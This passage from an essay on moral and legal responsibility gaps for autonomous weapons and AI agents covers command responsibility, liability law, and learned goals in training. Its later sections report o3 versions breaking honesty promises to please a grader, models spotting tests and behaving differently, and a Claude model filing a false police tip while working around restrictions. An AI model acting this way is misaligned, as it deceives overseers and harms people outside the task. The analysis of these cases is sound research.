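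An AI agent can also be the one giving instructions, with a person in the position of the boy in Grace's kitchen. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* considers an agent that hires people through online labour platforms to do physical tasks. Each person may see only a harmless-looking errand, as the boy did. The agent cannot have criminal intent, and its user may have given it a legal objective, in which case nobody has the state of mind that the crime requires. The paper proposes recklessness offences and, for risks that are common knowledge, strict liability, under which a court can convict without proof of a guilty mind. Strict liability would secure a conviction, but an unlucky user could fairly complain, like the general who signed the blank check, that being convicted did not make him culpable.

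### Commanders who should have known

Under command responsibility, a commander can be held responsible for a subordinate's crime without having wanted or ordered it. Ambos lists three requirements from modern case law. First, there must be a superior-subordinate relationship, which counts only if the superior has effective control, meaning the practical ability to stop subordinates from committing crimes. Second, the superior must have known, or had reason to know, that a subordinate was about to commit a crime or had committed one. Third, the superior must have failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

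Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be guilty if he should have known about his subordinates' crimes, but a civilian superior can be guilty only if he knew about them or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them.

Command responsibility is better suited to subordinates with goals of their own, because soldiers who commit atrocities often do so for their own reasons. A commander who had warnings of a massacre and could have stopped it may be guilty even if nobody ordered it. Taken literally, Sparrow's premise that nobody else is responsible for what an autonomous agent does would also rule out command responsibility for human troops.

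Command responsibility is an awkward fit for machines. It presupposes that a subordinate has committed a crime, and a machine without a guilty mind cannot commit one. Nor can a commander punish a machine in any ordinary sense, though he can take it out of service. Legislators could correct these defects by changing the doctrine's wording. Effective control is a harder problem, because a commander may have complete control over a weapon until he launches it and none afterwards if an enemy jams the link.

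Danaher thinks the doctrine will often fail for emergent autonomy, because it assumes that subordinates behave predictably enough for a commander to know what to expect. Whether it fails depends on what the commander has to know. He cannot know in advance that the weapon will misidentify a particular bus. But test reports showing that it confuses buses with troop carriers would put him on notice, and Ambos says such information can be enough if it indicates a need to investigate. Ignorance does not count against a superior who supervised properly and still failed to discover the crime, so a commander who tested the weapon well and found nothing would have a defence.

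### Recklessness and negligence

Unpredictability is less of a problem for doctrines with lower mental thresholds, because they do not require a person to foresee the particular event. A reckless person recognises a substantial risk and takes it anyway, while a negligent person fails to recognise a risk that a reasonable person in the same position would have recognised.

Danaher finds two disagreements about recklessness that matter for machines. One is whether the defendant must have considered the risk substantial, or only have known of a risk that the court considers substantial. A commander used to combat might think a risk minor when a jury would think it serious. The other is whether the defendant must have recognised the specific harm or only the general kind. Nearly every commander who uses an autonomous weapon will meet this requirement if a general awareness that civilians might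 die is enough, but few will if they must have foreseen harm to a particular group.

Philosophers also disagree about how specific foresight must be, but in criminal law the answer can decide whether someone goes to prison. Danaher warns that a very low threshold could discourage people from developing useful machines. He leaves open what a reasonable commander should foresee when a machine does something unprecedented.

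The mental element matters only if the deployer acted. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, therefore begins with whose act an attack is. Gaeta argues that the person who uses an autonomous weapon for an attack performs the act of attacking, as someone who fires a missile does, even if software picks the target. If the weapon malfunctions and hits civilians, the circumstances of the attack change, but it is still the user's attack. Gaeta rejects the view of some theorists that any movement of a machine is the machine's act, even if a person is steering it by remote control.

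Her argument covers weapons that carry out assigned tasks. It does not obviously cover the drone imagined earlier, which takes off to avenge destroyed robots before anyone has ordered an attack, because nobody used that drone to attack anything. Unlike unpredictability, a machine's choice of its own ends can therefore create a difficulty about the act itself, but only if the machine starts the attack without being sent.

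Once an act is attributed to the user, a court must still decide what the user knew, and war crimes courts apply different standards. According to Gaeta, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia seems to have required intent to attack but only recklessness about whether the targets were civilians. In the case of General Stanislav Galić, it was enough that the attacker "should have been aware" that the targets were civilians, which sounds closer to negligence. At the ICC, the attacker must intend the attack and be aware that the people under attack are civilians. The ICC does not require intent to attack civilians when an attack on a military target causes disproportionate civilian harm, but it can prosecute that crime only in wars between states.

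In the invented campaign of 1,000 missions, each mission has a one in 200 chance of a wrongful strike, so the general expects about five and can be 99.3% certain of at least one. But he does not know that the targets of any particular strike will be civilians. At the ICC, his near-certainty about the campaign would probably not count as the awareness the crime requires about the specific strike charged. A court that accepted recklessness as sufficient could consider whether the risk was reasonable.

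Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) argues that prosecution may be impossible even when the unlawful result was foreseeable, because nobody had the specific intent. This is a gap in criminal liability, but not necessarily in moral responsibility. A general who foresaw the deaths and had no good reason to risk them is to blame even if a court cannot convict. The machine's autonomy is only part of the cause, since the intent requirement would also protect someone who recklessly fired an inaccurate rocket. States could close the gap by redefining the crime.

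| Doctrine | What the prosecution must show about the person's mind | If the machine has ends of its own | If the machine is unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent agency, indirect perpetration | Intention or knowledge | Works if the person knew what the machine would do | Usually fails |
| Command responsibility | Knowledge, or for soldiers that they should have known | Works by analogy if there were warnings and the commander could intervene | Works only if there were warnings |
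| Recklessness | Awareness of a substantial risk | Works if the person knew that it might form dangerous aims | Works for known kinds of error |
| Negligence | That a reasonable person would have foreseen the risk | Works if a reasonable person would have expected such aims | Fails for harm of a kind nobody had reason to expect |

In every row, the result depends on what the person knew or should have known. If a machine chooses its own ends, that helps the defense mainly because the machine's behavior is harder to foresee.

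Where a person can supervise the machine, that can settle who is responsible. Gaeta describes a 2019 crash near Los Angeles in which a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light at high speed and killed two people in another car. The driver was prosecuted and convicted. It seems to have made no difference that the car was steering itself, because Tesla sells Autopilot as an aid to drivers, who must stay alert.

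### "The machine did it" as a defence

Companies sued for compensation in civil courts are less able to avoid liability by blaming a machine. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to travel to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay, because its actual policy required him to apply before the flight. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recounts the case in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), its analysis of a bill to prohibit such arguments. The committee acknowledged that it knew of no defendant who had succeeded with one.

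The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) became law and, according to the law firm Baker Botts, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of any other person or entity.

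The statute does not define "autonomously". Its definition of AI mentions systems with varying levels of autonomy, which suggests operational independence, but the prohibition is broad enough to cover a claim that the machine chose its own ends. A civil defendant in California can therefore no longer make the kind of argument Sparrow offers to excuse the officer, that the machine was the author of its own actions. Matthias's argument from unpredictability is still available. A manufacturer who may not blame the lift itself can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do, and the court will weigh that argument.

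Victims still have to prove their case. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the claimant in an ordinary negligence claim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused the injury, both in fact and closely enough for the law to count it as a cause. The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had feared that an earlier version of the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved, but the enacted text expressly protects such evidence. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, said the bill would not make it easier for victims to prove their case.

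If someone sued the operator of MJ Rathbun in California, he could not argue in his defense that the agent had written its post by itself, but he could argue that no reasonable person would have expected it to. He could also try to shift some of the loss to the companies whose models he used, though presumably not to the agent, which is neither a person nor a legal entity.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, note that people's legal responsibility for agents who act for them, or for machines that fail, depends on what was foreseeable and what precautions they took, so it is not absolute. The paper distinguishes "goal autonomy", which stays with the user of an AI agent, from "solution autonomy", which the user grants to the agent. In the terms used here, the agent may choose methods and subgoals but not ends. Reed and colleagues trace the legal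 difficulty to solution autonomy, because an agent free to choose its methods can do unexpected things in pursuit of a goal somebody else set.

They also explain why regulators cannot simply treat an agent like an employee, whose conduct a regulated firm has always had to answer for. An employer can usually guess how an employee will reason. An AI agent may mistake correlation for cause or tolerate risks its user never would, and its explanation of a decision may be unrelated to how it made that decision. The model's developer knows its weaknesses and the user knows how it will be used, but neither knows both. Each may honestly say that the harm was unforeseeable, although together they had enough information to foresee it.

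### Products that keep learning after sale

The European Union has gone further for defective products. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

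The Directive directly covers machines like Matthias's. In deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behavior should remain liable if that behavior causes harm. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale, but not if the defect came from software within the manufacturer's control. So, for the purposes of compensation, the manufacturer cannot defend itself by arguing that such software changed the machine after it left the factory.

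Proving a defect in a neural network could be very hard, so the Directive makes it easier for the claimant to prove a case. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only needs to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the manufacturer has to rebut the presumption.

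Unpredictability can still protect a manufacturer from liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence. The manufacturer's own ignorance of the defect is not enough, and neither is the unpredictability of a particular accident. If engineers could have discovered that a robot dog's learning program ignores small children, it should not matter that nobody could predict which child it would knock over. A completely new kind of failure is a harder case, and courts have yet to decide one under the new rules.

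The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. The child hit by the robot dog could therefore have a claim. The executive stuck on the 34th floor would have to rely on a contract or national law to recover the cost of his missed meeting, because the Directive does not cover purely financial loss.

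### Paying without being to blame

A manufacturer that loses a case under the Directive may have done nothing wrong. Suppose it tested the robot dog for years, hired outside engineers to look for dangers and warned parents about the rest, but a court still finds the dog less safe than people were entitled to expect. The manufacturer must pay for the child's broken arm. There are good reasons for this rule even if nobody deserves blame. The manufacturer can spread the cost over all its customers, and it can do more than the child's family to make the next version safer.

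So the payment neither refutes nor proves Matthias's claim that nobody is morally responsible. If the engineers had hidden a failed test, they would be to blame, but the family would receive the same compensation for the arm.

Negligence is closer to blame, because the claimant must show that someone fell below a reasonable standard of care. But the standard is external, so a conscientious but inexperienced developer might fail to meet it while doing her best. Most people would blame her less than a developer who cut corners to meet a deadline.

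States can likewise owe compensation for what their weapons do. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2022) treats state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility as separate frameworks. Some scholars argue that a sufficiently autonomous weapon might break the link to any human conduct for which the state is responsible. Gaeta replies that armed forces are organs of the state, so their attacks are the state's attacks whatever weapon they use. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that violates the rules to pay compensation if the case demands it. The relatives in Sparrow's argument might then receive money from a government without anyone standing trial, and Danaher's retribution gap would remain if they wanted somebody punished.

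### What governments mean by human control

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, mostly in terms of operational independence. A speaker from the Center for a New American Security said at the UN in 2015 that such a weapon need not learn, be self-aware or have free will, and is "simply a weapon that selects and engages targets on its own" (CNAS 2015). By this definition a weapon with fixed rules and an assigned mission counts as autonomous, though it creates neither Matthias's problem nor Sparrow's.

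In November 2026, the UN talks ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). No written statement released after the Shenzhen talks contained that agreement. In its account, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (quoted in Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

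Bessent's wording addresses operational independence, but it is loose. A human is involved if an officer approves each strike, and arguably also if she only orders the patrol. The Chinese wording is broader and could exclude a weapon that chose its own goals. If control requires being able to predict the weapon, as Matthias thought, it could also exclude unpredictable weapons. Neither statement specifies how much a person must know about a weapon before using it.

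Requiring approval for each attack might not ensure that knowledge, as Sparrow's example of the pilot and the hostile icon shows. Nathan Wood argues that armies can instead keep control and clear lines of responsibility by limiting in advance where an unsupervised weapon may operate and what it may attack. The commander of a drone confined to a stretch of empty sea for two hours may be better able to foresee the consequences than a hurried operator approving one strike after another over a city.

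## AI agents in 2025 and 2026: goals that nobody chose

People gave Matthias's lift its goal of short waits, while Sparrow's aircraft may itself have chosen revenge. An AI system can also acquire a goal during training that no designer intended and that the system never deliberated about. Such goals fit neither gap argument neatly.

### How training produces a learned goal

Developers first train a language model to predict text, and then usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored well. But the grader scores only the model's output. If two different aims lead to the same output on every training task, they earn the same score, even if the designers intended only one of them.

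*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right instead. When researchers moved the coin, the program often ran straight past it. The designers wanted it to get the coin, and the program never weighed that aim against running to the right.

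Training can also spread a trait that has nothing to do with the reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the process follows the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes a population. In its simplest form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it does not, so z̄ is the share of answers with the trait. The weight w is how strongly training favours an answer, and w̄ is the average weight. The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to get more weight, whatever the reason.

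Suppose that half of a model's answers flatter the user, and that 60% of the flattering answers are correct but only 40% of the others. The grader rewards only correctness, and a round of training gives each correct answer twice the weight of a wrong one. The covariance between flattery and weight is 0.05 and the average weight is 1.5, so the share of flattering answers rises by about 3 percentage points, to 53%. If this reweighting continued until only correct answers were left, 60% of them would be flattering. These numbers are invented, but when Soubki and colleagues trained real language models, their estimates closely tracked how the models' traits changed.

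A system has a goal if it changes what it does in order to keep getting the same result, so a habit of flattery alone is not a goal. To find out whether a system has a goal, researchers have to change its circumstances.

### Models that work for their grader

Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for one learned goal, pleasing the grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that shares the developers' aim.

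The researchers therefore changed what a model believed about its grader. They made two copies of the model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers always gave the grader and the leadership opposing preferences because a model that read only about the grader might have inferred that its developers wanted the same thing. They also tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

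They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest with its supervisor and breaking it to complete a programming task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
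|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version broke its promise close to 87% of the time even before it had seen any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to be dishonest. Its behavior changed when it learned that the grader valued honesty.

The researchers found the same trend in style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in a program. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions increasingly sided with the grader against users and leadership, while their choices between other parties changed comparatively little. These results come from programming tasks and versions that OpenAI did not release, so they do not show how often a released model behaves this way after safety training.

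Researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research have since tried to explain why such traits spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several training set-ups and models. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

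Varied training tasks can favor a habit of working out what the grader wants over tricks that work on only one kind of task. Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts, split evenly among the kinds of task. With ten kinds, a trick that works on only one can earn reward in 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 kinds, it can earn reward in only ten. The habit could earn reward in all 10,000 attempts in both cases. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result in a toy mathematical model, where reward-seeking reasoning can be very rare at the start and still dominate after training if the tasks are varied enough.

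### Whose goal is it?

Sparrow defines a fully autonomous agent as one whose actions originate in it and reflect ends it has chosen. The later version of o3 arguably meets the first condition, since nobody told it to break the promise and its own beliefs about the grader explain why it did. Hakli and Mäkelä would trace its values back to its engineers, as they do for every robot. But the engineers wanted a model that did what its users and developers intended. They caused the goal without intending it, so they are more like a breeder who selects dogs for speed and gets nervous ones than like Beth's brainwashers.

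It is harder to say whether breaking the promise reflects the model's ends. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that seek reward for its own sake from models that seek it as a means, for example to avoid modification. Both kinds behave alike when a grader is present, and the experiment was not designed to distinguish them. If o3 sought reward only as a means, nobody knows what goal the reward served.

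The goal of satisfying the grader fails the requirement of choice, because training strengthened the tendency gradually and the model never had to decide in favour of it. In some transcripts, o3 reasoned explicitly about how to satisfy its grader, but that is different from considering whether the grader's approval is worth having.

Sparrow could drop the requirement that an autonomous agent choose its ends by reasoning, since few people choose their deepest ends that way. But then Jackson would be excused if his dog tore up furniture simply because it enjoyed doing so, even though the dog never chose that end. Learned goals therefore give Sparrow's officer no new excuse. Either they fall short of autonomy as Sparrow defines it, or he has to relax the definition until it covers animals.

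A learned goal is also different from unpredictability. An unknown goal makes a system harder to predict, but discovering the goal can make the system easier to predict. Someone who knew that the later version of o3 sought reward, and what it believed its grader rewarded, could have guessed fairly reliably whether it would keep its promise. Learned goals therefore support Matthias's argument only where people do not know about them and have no reason to suspect them.

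### Should developers have expected it?

Although nobody could have predicted which promise o3 would break, developers now have at least as much warning about reward-seeking as Fischer and Tognazzini asked for in the case of the teenage Jeff. They thought it enough for him to foresee that he would treat some people badly. A developer that relies heavily on reinforcement learning, releases the model, and then finds that it deceives customers to get a better score can no longer say that nobody had reason to expect this kind of behaviour. In Europe, the research on reward-seeking could also weaken the defence that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

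This does not extend to every learned goal. Soubki and colleagues can calculate how fast flattery will spread only if somebody thinks to measure flattery. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments, because researchers lack a principled understanding of how an agent's training history determines what it will pursue in new situations. A developer may therefore know that its model could have acquired some unintended goal without knowing which one. The general who uses a learning weapon is in a similar position, since he knows only that he is taking a risk of unknown size.

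Testing gives a developer only a limited excuse. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise a conflict between grader and user as a test, and side with the user because they expect graders to reward that. A test for reward-seeking may therefore fail to detect a reward-seeking model, and a developer that knows this cannot treat good results as conclusive. Training on more varied tasks, the usual remedy, may not work either, because the scores never penalise a model for correctly guessing what the grader wants.

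The research bears much less on deployers. A travel agency that rents a model has no access to earlier versions and could not run the o3 experiment. It has to rely on what the developer discloses, much as Smith relied on his mechanic. The date of a harm also matters, because findings from July 2026 do not show what the operator of MJ Rathbun should have known in February, although the work on the coin game dates from 2022.

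Ignorance is a weak excuse for a developer that avoids this research when its competitors have described the danger in public. A company that refuses to look for such a danger is like John walking past the sign about the treadmill.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in a form indicating it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police later found the tip, which nobody had forwarded to them, marked as spam in the site's records.

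The model may have had no aim beyond its assigned task. It had to come up with something a visitor might do on the page, and sending a tip is the obvious choice on a page that asks for tips. The random selection supports this reading, because the model did not seek out the police. On a bookshop's page, it would presumably have tried to order a book. An aim of misleading detectives would also explain the tip, but nothing else in the case suggests that the model had one.

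The instructions were unusual because they asked the model to invent its own tasks. In a sense, Anthropic delegated the choice of aim as well as the choice of method. But any task the model came up with was still a means of completing the exercise, so the tip was a subgoal. Suppose a teacher hands a telephone to a class of eight-year-olds and tells each of them to think of a call and make it. If one of them calls the fire brigade, the teacher will have to explain the call, even though the child chose it.

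A learned goal may also have played a part. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four categories of action, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have. The company attributes most of the actions to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. If training has led a model to prioritize finishing the task over the limits people place on it, the model has a goal that no designer intended. One false tip cannot show that Haiku 4.5 had such a goal. Researchers would have to vary the page, the instructions and what the model believed about its grader, and see whether it still submitted the form.

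Anthropic had some warning of the general tendency. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a company statement about more serious incidents in other tests, named two problems with its models' behavior, including a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic said it had already described both problems in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. The incidents in those other tests make it harder to say that nobody had reason to expect behavior like the false tip.

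Responsibility for the tip is easier to trace than in most cases involving AI agents. Reed and colleagues worried about knowledge divided between a model's developer and its user, but here Anthropic was both. It also decided to let the model act on live pages chosen at random, and a program that does this for long enough will reach a form with real consequences. To use invented figures, if one page in 10,000 had such a form, a test on 20,000 pages would have an 86% chance of reaching at least one. Whether Anthropic was negligent depends on what it had done to prevent such submissions and on whether the test could have used copies of the pages instead.

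Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, would hold Anthropic answerable even if it had not been negligent. Their example is a research leader whose AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approved each reply, the secretary would save her no time, so before it starts she has to set rules, values and conditions for referring matters to her, and afterwards she has to inspect its work. They argue that she is answerable because she had this earlier chance to take precautions.

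They also identify four points where such oversight can fail. The person in charge may specify the wrong rules, the rules may not translate properly into the system, the agent may not comply, or the person may not inspect the results. Either the first or the third could explain the false tip, and Anthropic is the one that can find out which. Learned goals make compliance the weakest point. A reward-seeking secretary might follow every rule only while it believed somebody was grading it.

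The delay in telling the police was a separate failure. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, reports police complaints that nobody had told them for months. No machine decided how often to check the test records or when to call the police, so neither sense of autonomy could excuse the delay. Either Anthropic did not notice the tip until the autumn, in which case it had let a model act on public websites without promptly reviewing what it did, or it noticed earlier and somebody chose to wait. It had a strong reason to search its records from 30 July, when it publicly reported other incidents. Anthropic owes the police an explanation, and a good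 one might be that going through a large number of tests takes weeks.

Anthropic has since accepted some of this responsibility. It briefed the White House, notified the agencies involved, and said it was changing how it trains its models. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that the company also cut off web access for its internal tests. Anthropic said the real-world impact of the cases it had found was minimal. In Philadelphia this was partly luck, since a convincing tip could have taken up days of a detective's time or raised a family's hopes.

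### An impossibility theorem

The false tip involved one company and one model, while *The Accountability Horizon* concerns groups in which people and AI agents influence each other. In one of its examples, AI agents in a hospital override the doctors' rules and reallocate ventilators based on their own forecasts, and a patient dies. The doctor did not make the decision, and the developer could not have foreseen it.

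The paper proves that, above a certain level of autonomy, no method of dividing responsibility among individuals can satisfy four conditions:

- Attributability: only those who causally contributed to an outcome are responsible for it.
- Foreseeability Bound: nobody's responsibility exceeds their own ability to predict the outcome.
- Non-Vacuity: for every type of outcome, at least one individual has a more than trivial share.
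- Completeness: the shares add up to the whole, with nothing left over.

The theorem assumes that each AI agent has an autonomous policy of its own that produces a definite part of its behavior. It also assumes a feedback loop that includes at least one person and one machine. Finally, every machine's autonomy must exceed 1 − 1/n, where n appears to be the number of participants in the smallest such loop.

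The paper calculates a machine's autonomy for this purpose by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often the machine acts in ways its human supervisor would not approve, and the other is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. A machine that scores 0.8 and 0.7 has an autonomy of 0.56, which is above the threshold of 0.5 for a loop of two but below the threshold of about 0.67 for a loop of three.

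The threshold makes sense if a machine with autonomy Λ lets each participant predict at most a share 1 − Λ of the outcome. Then n participants can bear at most n(1 − Λ) of the responsibility between them. When Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n, this total is less than 1, so some responsibility is left over and Completeness fails.

The paper also measures how far a machine's objectives diverge from its supervisor's, but the threshold does not depend on this measure. The theorem could apply even to machines whose objectives match their supervisors' exactly. It therefore descends from Matthias's argument and does not support Sparrow's.

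The proof shows what follows from the four conditions, but there are good reasons to reject two of them as conditions on blame. In Himmelreich's Random Killing, the killer has only an even chance of predicting which victim will die. The Foreseeability Bound implies that he is at most half responsible for the death, which is absurd. Completeness treats responsibility as a fixed quantity to be shared out, but the mechanic Jones is no less to blame if Smith knew that Jones skipped work.

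Completeness is more plausible for compensation, because a victim's losses add up to a definite sum. But the Foreseeability Bound does not fit compensation, since strict liability makes people pay for harm they could not predict. Courts can also require each of several defendants to pay the whole sum. The paper cites this rule as a precedent for the shared forms of accountability it recommends above the threshold, so even by the paper's own account, the theorem does not show that nobody can be held responsible.

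According to the paper, no amount of extra oversight can remove the impossibility at a fixed level of autonomy. But the hospital could lower that level by letting the agents reallocate ventilators only in ways that a doctor would approve. For levels below the threshold, the paper constructs methods that meet all four conditions.

### Agents without owners

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an AI agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, and the agent keeps running for years before it does some harm for which no living person is responsible.

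The agent operates with extreme independence, but it need not be unpredictable or have ends of its own. Its builder gave it the aim of staying in operation, and earning money is a means to that. The builder also chose to deploy it and could have set a shutdown date. If the builder should have foreseen that kind of harm, then the builder was responsible for it and is now dead, which is closer to the case of the chewing gum on the pavement than to a responsibility gap. The builder has a better excuse if the harm comes thirty years later, in circumstances that nobody could have imagined. By then, though, other people may be able to stop the agent. A hosting company that knows what the agent is doing and keeps taking its money is answerable for that choice.

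Leibo and colleagues propose a remedy from maritime law. Shipowners are often far away or hidden behind shell companies, so courts can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay a claim, even though nobody thinks the ship is conscious. A court could similarly seize an agent's money or order the "arrest" of its software. The agent would need a stable identity for this to work, for example through registration with a trusted authority.

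This would be a useful way to compensate victims, though software is harder to arrest than a ship because somebody may have copied it. An agent with an empty account also cannot pay anyone, though compulsory insurance might help with that. The proposal addresses liability but not blameworthiness. Leibo and colleagues regard personhood as a bundle of obligations that societies assign because doing so is useful, and they are willing to separate culpability from consciousness. But calling an agent culpable because it is convenient does not make the agent deserve blame, just as signing the blank check did not make the general deserve it.

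### Functional free will

In 2025 the philosopher Frank Martela argued that some agents built on language models have free will in a functional sense. He draws on Christian List's view that free will requires goals, real alternatives, and intentions that control what one does. He also follows Daniel Dennett in asking whether we need to attribute these things to a system to explain and predict its behavior. His examples are Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, and an imaginary assassin drone. Voyager sets itself tasks, works out how to do them, and changes its plans when they fail. Martela thinks we cannot explain this without supposing that Voyager has goals and chooses between options, though he does not claim that it is conscious.

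Voyager mostly chooses subgoals rather than ends. Its designers told it to discover as many different things as possible, and it picks each task to serve that goal. A drone that decides how to reach its victim is likewise choosing a means to somebody else's end.

Functional free will is also too common to support a gap argument. A cat deciding whether to jump onto a shelf has a goal and more than one option, and its intentions affect what it does. We explain its behavior this way, but we don't blame it if it breaks a vase. Martela accepts that free will is not sufficient for moral responsibility. If an agent can have free will without being responsible, a responsibility gap depends on whether that free will excuses the people behind the agent. The adult in Nyholm's bank robbery example was to blame even though the child he used had goals and could have done otherwise, and a person who sends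 an assassin drone after a victim has no better excuse.
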